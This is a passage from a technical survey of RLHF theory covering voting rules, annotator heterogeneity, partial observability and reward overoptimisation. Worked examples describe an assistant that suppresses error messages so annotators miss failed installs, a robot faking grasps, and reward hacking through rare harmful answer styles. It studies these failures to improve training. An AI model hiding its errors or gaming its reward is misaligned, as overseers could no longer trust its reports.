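If RLHF implicitly applies a voting rule, engineers could choose that rule deliberately. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, among rules that award points for each place in an annotator's ranking, only Borda count can be computed from pooled pairwise percentages, which excludes plurality voting, where only first places count. The Copeland rule, which is not a points rule, can also be computed from these percentages. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design loss functions that correspond to different voting rules and work out which desirable properties each one satisfies.

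The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues makes a similarly small change to the loss. It fits the reward to put as many pairs as possible in the order annotators chose, ignoring the size of the reward gap. Suppose people's departures from average utility are symmetric, so that for every person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. Annotators then split 50–50 on two responses with equal average utility, and raising one response's average tips the majority towards it. The majority's choice on each pair therefore agrees with average utility, and so does the fitted ranking. Ordinary RLHF can still get the ranking wrong under the same assumption.

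In tests on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry, the estimator's disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%, and the angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°. An angle of 90° would mean the two were unrelated, so 41° is still a large error. Symmetry also fails in the Pell Grant example that motivated the research, where a large group cares a little and a small group cares a lot. The sign estimator would favor the large group's preference. So would any sensible rule that uses only the pooled comparisons, because with two responses those comparisons amount to a single number, the 80% to 20% split.

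Real reward models are also limited because they cannot give every response an arbitrary score. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others showing that a reward model whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another that everyone prefers, which Borda count never does. As a crude example, if a model's only feature is length and annotators prefer the longer response in most pairs, the model will score longer responses higher, even in a pair where everyone preferred the shorter one. Later research showed that richer models can fail in the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm for weighted-sum rewards that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the Bradley–Terry fit does, on both synthetic and real data. Whether the algorithm can be extended to non-linear reward models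 remains an open question.

### Keeping track of who answered

The impossibility results assume that comparisons are anonymous, but some researchers drop that assumption. If annotators split 50–50 on a pair of responses, everyone might be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer each response. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. If each person judged the pair twice, indifferent people would often contradict themselves, while people with strong preferences almost never would. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of preference types in models where utility is a weighted sum of features. An engineer could then optimise average utility, or a fairer objective such as Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities. For example, a response worth 2 to everyone has the same average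 utility as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but for two people, one from each half, the products are 4 and 3.

Collecting several comparisons from each annotator is not enough if training then pools them. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning in this case, because neither method uses information about which comparisons came from the same person.

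Reward models can account for differences between annotators in several ways. Mixture models assume a few unobserved types of annotator and fit a reward for each. Liu and colleagues describe other models that estimate each annotator's consistency, let that consistency vary with the kind of prompt, or make the reward depend directly on information about the annotator. In one of these, the score is $v^\top \Theta\, \phi(x,y)$, where $v$ describes the annotator, $\phi(x,y)$ describes the prompt and response, and $\Theta$ is a matrix of fitted weights. A chatbot with such a model could mention the grant to the students who would benefit from it.

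Personalisation works less well when a response affects someone other than the user. Instructions for a weapon may suit the person who asked but endanger others, so the helpful and harmless labels in Anthropic's data still need combining. Liu and colleagues see the choice of target as the central difficulty, since an engineer could aim for average utility, a subgroup's utility, each person's utility, or a robust compromise. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups in proportion to their size. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and others, maximises the utility of the worst-off group.

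There is little evidence that these methods produce a better chatbot. The tests of distributional preference learning and the sign estimator measured how well rewards matched preferences, and the results on distortion are theorems. MaxMin-RLHF is an exception because it was used to train language models, with reported gains for minority groups over ordinary RLHF, but the researchers constructed those groups themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes some of the connections between social choice and personalised, max-min or Nash methods as still at the preprint stage and not settled practice.

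## What does RLHF reward when annotators see only part of what the model did?

Hidden context is information that the reward model lacks. Annotators can lack information too. In 2017, a simulated robot at OpenAI learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object, so that it looked to annotators as if it was grasping the object.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and a hand that hovers in front of the object is worth 0. The two look the same on camera, and an annotator who sees that image is 90% sure it shows a grasp, so the annotator rates it at its expected value, 9. A robot that tries to grasp succeeds 60% of the time. Failed attempts are worth 0, and the annotator can see that they failed and rates them 0. Trying is therefore worth 6 on average but gets an average rating of $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$, while hovering is worth 0 and is always rated 9. Training on these ratings favours hovering,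 even though the annotator judges sensibly from the available evidence.

### How good the behaviour looks

Lang and colleagues built a general model of this situation. The policy acts in the world and produces a trajectory $\tau$ with a true return $G(\tau)$. The annotator sees only an observation $O(\tau)$, such as a video or a log file, and several trajectories can produce the same one. The annotator knows that the view is partial, and forms a belief $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$, which gives a probability to each trajectory $\tau'$ that might have happened. An observation then looks as good as the average return under that belief:

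$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau').$$

Annotators choose between two observations by the Bradley–Terry model, using $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$. The engineers run ordinary RLHF, which assumes that annotators saw everything. The log-odds of each choice equal the difference in $G_{\text{obs}}$, so with unlimited comparisons RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant and treats it as the true return. If annotators do see everything, the same calculation recovers $G$ and therefore the best policy.

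The engineers want a policy with a high average true return, $J(\pi)$, but the policy they train maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. $J_{\text{obs}}$ measures how good the policy's behaviour looks to the annotator. Direct preference optimisation has the same target, because it fits the same comparisons.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

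An annotator can err in two directions. For each trajectory, Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error,

$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\, G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)).$$

At most one of these errors is above zero for any trajectory. Their averages over a policy's trajectories are $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. In the robot example, hovering has an average overestimation error of 9. Trying to grasp has an average underestimation error of 0.6, because 60% of attempts succeed and each success looks 1 worse than it is.

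A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if annotators overestimate it more (higher $\bar E^+$) and it also looks better (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$). The model need not intend to deceive, because Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whereas some other researchers count behaviour as deceptive only if it is intentional.

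A policy shows overjustification if, compared with a reference policy, annotators underestimate it less (lower $\bar E^-$) but it performs worse (lower $J$). Informing an annotator is normally good, and it becomes a fault only when the harm outweighs the benefit. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. Fifteen minutes would cover last week's work and leave time to plan the next step. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser understands it better, but they have no time left to plan.

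Theorem 4.5 in their paper shows that RLHF can go wrong in this model only in these ways. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be one optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof begins with the fact that $G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau) = E^+(\tau) - E^-(\tau)$ for every trajectory. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

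$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

$\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but is worse, so its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower. Both sides of the equation are therefore larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, which can happen only if $\bar E^+$ is higher or $\bar E^-$ is lower. If $\bar E^+$ is higher, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If $\bar E^-$ is lower, it shows overjustification, because it is also worse.

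The theorem establishes the kind of failure but not its size, so the change in either error could be tiny. It also compares policies trained without a KL penalty, but most of the argument still holds with one. The penalty enters both objectives in the same way and cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so a penalised policy trained on how good its behaviour looks to annotators must still have a higher $\bar E^+$ or a lower $\bar E^-$ than a penalised policy trained on the true return.

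The word "overjustification" fits some cases badly. The hovering robot meets both definitions, since it performs worse than the robot that attempts the task and annotators underestimate it less. But it hasn't justified anything to them, and they underestimate it less because it does no good work that they could underestimate.

### An assistant that can hide its errors

In the paper's main example, an assistant works in a user's terminal and the annotator reads only the log. The assistant first installs Nvidia's graphics drivers, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. A successful installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a short suffix to the install command to discard error messages, so that the log still shows a success but has no trace of a failure. Hiding a failure subtracts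 a further $r$ because the annotator dislikes it.

A log that mentions the drivers and is silent about CUDA has two explanations. Either the assistant stopped after the drivers, or it tried, failed and hid the error. Let $p_H$ be the annotator's suspicion, the probability given to the second explanation. The silent log then looks worth $1 - p_H(5+r)$, while a log with a visible failure is worth $1 - 5 = -4$. Hiding errors changes nothing when the installation succeeds, so it looks better overall exactly when

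$$1 - p_H(5+r) > -4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 83%, so annotators must be very suspicious of silent logs before RLHF stops rewarding hidden errors. With $r = 20$ the threshold is 20%. It therefore helps a lot if annotators strongly dislike concealment, because even a small suspicion of it makes a silent log look bad to them. The table gives the average returns when the installation succeeds half the time and $r = 1$.

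| After the drivers, the assistant | True value $J$ | How it looks at 50% suspicion | How it looks at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The best policy installs CUDA and logs any errors. RLHF selects this policy when annotators' suspicion of hidden errors is 90%. At 50%, it selects the policy that hides errors, whose return annotators overestimate by 1.5 on average.

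More suspicion does not always help. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. Stopping is worth 1, while attempting the installation with normal logging is worth −2.5. But at 90% suspicion, the annotator takes the silent log for a hidden failure and values stopping at −4.4. RLHF then selects an assistant that attempts the installation and leaves the likely error in the log to show that it hid nothing. This is overjustification, since the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 while the true value falls by 3.5.

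If annotators were less suspicious, the same assistant would hide its errors, and no level of suspicion would make it stop. An assistant that tries and hides errors leaves the same silent log as one that stops, except in the 10% of cases where it visibly succeeds, so it always looks better to annotators than one that stops. Lang and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF cannot find the best policy here when the chance of success is above zero and below one third.

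### An assistant that pays to be seen

In the second example, the assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so it is silent both when NumPy installs successfully and when the assistant never tries to install it. The assistant can switch on verbose logging, which records successes but also adds detail that the annotator would rather not read. Let $p_D$ be the annotator's trust, the probability they assign to a successful installation when the log is silent.

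If stopping after Python is worth 0, a successful installation is worth 5, a failed one is worth −1, and a successful one with verbose logging is worth 4. If the installation succeeds half the time, the averages are as follows.

| After Python, the assistant | True value | How it looks at 10% trust | How it looks at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| installs NumPy with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
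| installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At 90% trust, RLHF selects the assistant that stops, because the annotator credits it with an installation it never attempted. The selection switches at 30% trust, and at 10% RLHF selects verbose logging, which gives up 0.5 of true value to show that the work was done.

Default logging is the best policy, but RLHF never selects it, however trusting the annotators are. Stopping leaves the same silent log as a successful default installation and cannot produce a visible failure, so it always looks better to annotators. Training them to be more trusting or more sceptical would only change which mistake the assistant makes.

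### Fixed beliefs and deterministic observations

The theorem assumes that the same trajectory always produces the same observation. If the observation can vary, RLHF does not learn $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly. Suppose one trajectory appears to have a reward 4 higher than another half the time and an equal reward the other half, so the average gap is 2. Annotators would prefer it 74% of the time, and the reward model would learn a gap of 1.05. Averaging percentages before converting them to rewards loses information, as it did when a reward model pooled different annotators.

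The more important assumption is that the annotator's belief stays the same whatever policy produced the log. Lang and colleagues point out that if the annotator knew the policy and reasoned perfectly about the world, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ and the problem would disappear. The annotator's belief would then match how often each trajectory occurs given each observation, so overestimates and underestimates would cancel over the policy's trajectories. An annotator who knew that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and hides errors would read every silent log as a failure and correctly value it at 3.

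Real annotators do not know the policy, which changes during training. They might learn its habits if engineers collected new comparisons after each round, but the assistant could then repeatedly stop and resume hiding errors. Once annotators notice hidden failures, their suspicion might rise from 50% to above 83%, and training would remove the behavior. Logs that show no errors would then come only from assistants that had stopped hiding them, so suspicion would fall and training would reward hiding errors again.

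The rest of the model idealizes the annotator as a single person with a fixed reward who never tires and averages correctly over everything that might have happened. Lang and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive.

### Can a learner that knows the annotator's beliefs recover the reward?

Ordinary RLHF goes wrong partly because it uses the wrong model of the annotator. If the engineers knew exactly what the annotator saw and believed, and fitted the reward with the correct choice model, the comparisons would determine how good each observation looks to the annotator. The engineers would still have to infer the returns of the underlying trajectories.

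This is a problem in linear algebra. Put the beliefs in a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. In the CUDA example, take three trajectories, a success with normal logging, a success with errors suppressed, and a visible failure. Both successes produce the same log, and suppose the annotator thinks normal logging is 80% likely when reading it. The first row below stands for the log of a success and the second for the log of a failure:

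$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 11 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Returns of 6, 31 and −4 would give the same result, because $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 31 = 11$. The matrix maps the difference between the two lists, $(-5, 20, 0)$, to zero. The set of all such differences is the kernel of the matrix, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, and they cannot be detected from comparisons.

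If the learner chose 6 and 31, its reward function would strongly favor suppressing errors, and the trained assistant would hide its failures even though the engineers had modelled the annotator perfectly. In this example, that lowers the average true reward by 0.5. The loss grows without limit as the penalty $r$ for hiding increases, because the comparisons allow any reward, however high, for a success with errors suppressed. Potential shaping also leaves the reward undetermined, but it doesn't change the best policy.

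Not every difference in the kernel is a real possibility. A return must be the sum of the rewards of the states along the way, and the returns that can arise in this way form a set written $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is the matrix that adds up rewards. Lang and colleagues prove that the returns that fit the comparisons are the true return plus any element of

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

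up to a constant. They call this intersection the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the return.

In the NumPy example, the values can be recovered without ambiguity, even though the annotator can't tell a silent success from stopping after Python. The value of stopping follows from logs that have only one explanation. It equals the value of installing Python and then visibly failing with NumPy, plus the value of doing nothing, minus the value of failing with NumPy at the outset, so the penalty for failure cancels. Relative to stopping, an annotator who gives a silent log a 10% chance of being a success values it at 0.5, so a silent success must be worth $0.5/0.1 = 5$, which is correct. In the CUDA example, by contrast, no other log separates the two successes.

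Noisy observations are less harmful than missing ones. Suppose an annotator reads a gauge that shows whether a task succeeded, the gauge is wrong 20% of the time, and success and failure are equally likely beforehand. After a "success" reading, the annotator expects a value of 0.8 times the value of success plus 0.2 times the value of failure. After a "failure" reading, the weights are swapped. The gap between these two expected values is 0.6 times the true gap, so a learner that knows the error rate can divide by 0.6 to recover the true gap. Lang and colleagues prove that noise of this kind leaves the return determined even if the learner does not know which reading the annotator saw, provided the annotator reasons by Bayes' rule and rules nothing out in advance. Their condition fails for some kinds of noise, such as when the distribution of readings from one state is the average of the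 distributions from two others.

### How belief-aware learning performed

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on the terminal examples. A simulated annotator supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct trajectories, and the reward model was a list of one number per state. The table shows what each trained assistant did in the four cases, which all used a penalty of 1.

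| Case | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learning |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Installs and hides errors | Installs and hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Installs and logs errors | Stops (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Stops | Installs with default logging (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Installs with verbose logging | Installs with default logging (best) |

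Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and belief-aware learning found the best policy in three. The theory predicts the two NumPy successes. Ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck, so it is weaker evidence. In all three successes, the annotator underestimates the policy that the learner selected, by 5.4 in the second CUDA case. A belief-aware learner can still select such a policy because it takes the annotator's beliefs into account.

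The experiments also varied the annotator's beliefs and the penalty to see when ordinary RLHF changed its behaviour. In the CUDA example, the change came exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, four settings disagreed with the theory, probably because no assignment of rewards to states can reproduce $G_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good the trajectories look to the annotator. Under any such assignment, the value of stopping can be computed as a sum over three other logs. This sum fails for $G_{\text{obs}}$ in the NumPy example because the annotator credits stopping with some chance of a silent success, so the reward model could only approximate $G_{\text{obs}}$. In the CUDA example, $G_{\text{obs}}$ satisfies the sum.

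These experiments gave the learner the annotator's true beliefs. Engineers would have to estimate them, and a robustness theorem covers small mistakes. Suppose there is no ambiguity, and the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most $\rho$. If $\rho$ is small enough, the error in the inferred return $\tilde G$ satisfies

$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho\,\|G\|\; XY\,(12XY^2 + 1),$$

where $Y$ is the size of the belief matrix on the returns that rewards can produce, and $X$ is large when some differences between such returns barely affect how the observations look. The error therefore shrinks to zero as the beliefs become more accurate, and so does the loss from training on $\tilde G$.

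How small the error must be depends on the case. In the NumPy example at 10% trust, a silent log looks worth 0.5 to the annotator, and a learner that assumes trust is $q$ infers that a silent success is worth $0.5/q$. Default logging beats verbose logging only if this exceeds 4, so an engineer who estimates trust at 13% instead of 10% will train the assistant to use verbose logging. At 90% trust, the same learner selects default logging whatever estimate the engineer uses. Errors matter most when the annotator thinks the true explanation is unlikely, because that explanation then contributes little to the log's apparent value.

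Ambiguity is a harder problem than small errors. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions fit the comparisons, but their optimal policies are even worse than the one ordinary RLHF selects. A learner that accounts for annotators' beliefs but picks arbitrarily among the return functions that fit could therefore do worse than ordinary RLHF. Lang and colleagues call for methods that act conservatively under this uncertainty. One candidate is the worst-case choice that Lazzati and Metelli propose for ambiguous feedback, though it requires a limit on the size of rewards.

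### Beliefs about a few features

Nobody could write down the belief matrix for a language-model agent, because it would need a row for every log and a column for everything that might have happened, and its entries differ between annotators. If annotators reason from what they expect the model to do, engineers also have to know those expectations. People do not hold beliefs about the full state of a computer, so a model could not be trained to predict such beliefs either. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest modelling what annotators expect about the few features that matter to them.

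In the CUDA example, the features might be whether CUDA works and whether the assistant hid an error. Both successful trajectories then have the same features, since there was no error to hide, so they must have the same value and cannot have returns of 6 and 31. The features can rule out some returns that comparisons cannot, but they rest on an assumption about what people care about. An annotator who objects to suppressing errors even when none occur, because it would have hidden any failure, would violate that assumption.

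### Showing annotators more, or asking the model

It may be easier to improve what annotators see, for example by using hindsight feedback, which they give after the outcome is known. If annotators judge the NumPy task a day later, after the user has tried to import the library, they can tell a silent success from a decision to stop. Every policy then looks exactly as good as it is, and ordinary RLHF selects default logging.

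The same delay helps little in the CUDA example, because the user finds CUDA missing whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. A silent log is therefore as ambiguous as before. Hindsight would help only if the failed installation left damage that the user noticed. Some outcomes also take months to appear, or have many causes besides the model's answer.

Engineers could also have annotators inspect the complete record in a share $f$ of cases. If the reward model learns the average of the judgments with and without inspection, the checks have the same effect as raising suspicion from $p_H$ to $p_H + f(1-p_H)$. The average is an approximation, for the reason given above about mixing percentages. At 50% suspicion and a penalty of 1, the model no longer gains by hiding errors when $f$ exceeds two thirds. A penalty of 4 lowers this threshold to about 11%. Lang and colleagues cite research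 by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose on how to divide a budget between costly full observations and cheap partial ones.

Annotators could also ask the model what it did. The model has information about whether it hid an error, so an honest answer would bring annotators close to full observation. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the problem of getting such answers "eliciting latent knowledge", and Lang and colleagues describe it as unsolved. RLHF cannot simply train the model to answer honestly, because annotators would have to judge the answers' truth from the same partial log. If a false "I did not attempt the installation" looks as credible as a true one, both get the same reward.

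A model that reports on its own work also violates an assumption of the theory. Lang and colleagues let observations depend only on the state of the world, so the assistant can influence what annotators see only by changing that state. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover an example they mention, in which an AI manages someone's money and assures the owner that the investments are growing while they shrink.

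### When the learner has a partial view too

So far the policy has seen the whole state and only the annotator's view has been limited, but the policy can be the one with the limited view instead. A chatbot sees the user's words and clicks, but not the user's goals, mood or understanding, and the reward may depend on all of them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner in this position. The learner first estimates how the hidden state changes and what observations each state produces. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn each record of observations and actions into beliefs about the hidden state, and fits a Bradley–Terry reward to features of those beliefs.

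Since the estimated model of the world is not exact, the beliefs contain errors, and the errors enter the reward. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the final error by the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\rho\sqrt N}\right)}_{\text{too few comparisons}} + \underbrace{O\!\left(\frac{T\,\epsilon_b}{\rho\sqrt\zeta}\right)}_{\text{wrong beliefs}} + \underbrace{O\!\left(\sqrt\zeta\right)}_{\text{regularisation}}.$$

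Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of reward features, $T$ the length of a trajectory and $\epsilon_b$ the average error in the beliefs. The constant $\zeta$ keeps the estimate stable when the data contain little information about some feature, and $\rho$ (unrelated to the $\rho$ in the robustness theorem) measures how informative the least informative comparison can be. With the paper's choice of $\zeta$, the last two terms together are of order $\sqrt{\epsilon_b}$. More comparisons shrink only the first term, and they improve the bound little once $N$ exceeds order $1/\epsilon_b$. To halve the last two terms, the engineers would need to cut $\epsilon_b$ to about a quarter of its value.

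The constants are large because the first two terms both contain $1/\rho$, which is about 22,000 if the returns of two trajectories can differ by as much as 10. The bound is therefore a better guide to how the errors scale than to how big they are.

The result also needs the world to forget. Under a Bayesian filter, a mistaken belief at one step feeds into the next, and Zolnouri and Cayci keep the errors from building up by requiring

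$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1,$$

where $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states that follow any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. If some pair of states never produces the same observation, $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0 and any two states must lead to next states that overlap by more than three quarters. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for worlds that are nearly deterministic. A computer is such a world, since a deleted file stays deleted and a finished installation stays finished. In both terminal examples $\kappa_P$ is 0 and the condition fails.

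Their annotators also choose as if they held the correct beliefs, so the analysis doesn't model cases like a hidden error message. An assistant that reads files its user never opens while guessing at what the user wants faces both problems at once, and neither paper's theorems cover that combination.

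## Does an accurate reward model guarantee a well-behaved policy?

An accurate reward model does not guarantee a well-behaved policy. Wrong choice models, disagreement between annotators and unseen steps all put errors into the reward. Suppose an engineer has removed nearly all of these errors, and the reward model ranks more than 99% of fresh test pairs correctly. These pairs resemble the ones annotators compared, which mostly contain responses the starting model often writes. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake. The trained policy can end up mostly giving responses that were rare in the comparison data and that the engineer has hardly tested the reward model on.

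### An error on one response in a thousand

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues call this problem an error-regret mismatch. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper illustrates the mismatch with a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests. Harmful answers come in many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some styles will hardly ever appear in the comparison data.

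A made-up example shows how much damage one such style can do. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmful request 60% of the time, gives a plainly written harmful answer 39.9% of the time, and gives the emoji version 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 3 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer in either style. The reward model scores refusals and plain answers correctly but gives the emoji version 6. If the comparisons use answers sampled from the starting model, the average error is $0.001 \times 6 = 0.006$, or 0.2% of the range of true rewards. A test set of 1,000 comparisons would contain about two emoji answers.

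The table shows the policies that KL-penalised training aims for, using the formula $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ from the section on pairwise comparisons.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Refusals | Emoji answers | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | 60% | 0.1% | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 94% | 3.1% | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 4.20 | 1.79 |
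| 0.3 | 2.7% | 97% | 5.92 | 0.08 |

At $\beta = 1$, training helps a great deal. At $\beta = 0.3$, the average score doubles again, but the chatbot answers nearly every harmful request.

### Safe and unsafe data

Fluri and colleagues ask which data distributions rule this out. For a single prompt, let $D$ be the distribution of responses in the data, $r$ the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward model. Measure regret on a scale where the best policy has 0 and the worst has 1. The distribution $D$ is safe, for an error limit $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model that satisfies

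$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat r(y) - r(y)|}{\max r - \min r}\right] \le \epsilon$$

leads to an optimal policy with regret below $L$. Their full definition covers decisions with many steps.

The first result is that if $D$ gives every response some probability, a small enough $\epsilon$ makes $D$ safe. The proof is short for a single prompt and true rewards between 0 and 1. The policy picks a response $\hat y$ over the best response $y^*$ only if $\hat r(\hat y) \ge \hat r(y^*)$, so its regret is at most the error on $\hat y$ plus the error on $y^*$. Let $\min D$ be the probability of the rarest response. The two errors can't add up to more than $\epsilon / \min D$, because otherwise the average error would exceed $\epsilon$. $D$ is therefore safe whenever $\epsilon < L \min D$.

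However, the condition is demanding. If the rarest response appears once in a billion and the engineer will accept a regret of 10%, the average error must stay below one part in ten billion. Fluri reports that the general bound also depends on the rarest step in the data and is tight up to a constant factor, so a better proof would not relax the condition much.

The second result fixes the error limit $\epsilon$ first, as an engineer would. If the worst response makes up less than a share $\epsilon$ of the data, a reward model can score it just above the best response and be correct everywhere else. The average error is then about the worst response's share of the data, which is within the limit, but the optimal policy for this reward model always gives the worst response.

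Collecting different data may not help either. If harmful answers come in 200 separate styles, at least one style must make up 0.5% of the data or less, however the engineer divides the data among them. With an error limit of 1%, no distribution is safe. Fluri and colleagues also expressed the exact conditions for safety without a penalty as linear constraints on $D$, but calculating those constraints requires the true reward.

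### What the KL penalty can guarantee

If training penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, a small enough error in the reward model still guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the starting one. This holds provided the starting policy isn't already the best under the penalised objective. With an exact reward model, training would only move the policy if the gain in reward outweighed the penalty, and a small enough error cannot reverse that gain.

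The guarantee can also fail at a fixed error under the usual RLHF procedure, which samples pairs from the starting model, trains the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and optimizes the policy with a KL penalty. The theorem for this procedure states that the data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad response that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. A reward model can then be accurate to within the fixed error on the data and still lead to a badly behaved policy.

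The KL penalty does not prevent this. A much rarer response needs only a somewhat higher score to overcome the penalty (see the section on pairwise comparisons), but its weight in the data shrinks in proportion to its probability, so an error large enough to overcome the penalty is easier to miss. If the emoji answer had a starting probability of one in a million and $\beta = 1$, a score of 18.5 would raise its probability to about 90% but add only 0.0000185 to the average error, about 300 times less than in the original example.

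Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study which kinds of reward error make a KL penalty ineffective. They write the score as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than it. These policies give an answer with an enormous score a tiny fraction of the time. If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, weakening the penalty raises utility without limit.

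Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and most of the evidence pointed to light-tailed scores. They also searched for text that the larger model scored very highly. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of true quality in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

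### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers had measured the rise and fall of true reward before Fluri and colleagues proved their theorems. Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the annotators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised against the smaller models using reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

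In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves had the forms

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the size of the reward model. Under the first formula the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$, and going twice as far removes all of it. They fitted this formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

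Larger reward models and more data reduced the fall in the gold score. The scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

They also explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the errors were independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high reward-model scores would select partly for noise, but the true reward would keep rising. With equal variance in noise and true reward, each extra point of reward-model score would bring half a point of true reward. They attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the training distribution, where Fluri and colleagues also place their errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment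 Algorithms* (2024) showed that the second formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the gold score.

The most recent measurements concern how much data supports how much optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the choice of a response as picking from a set of independent, normally distributed rewards. They prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

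$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

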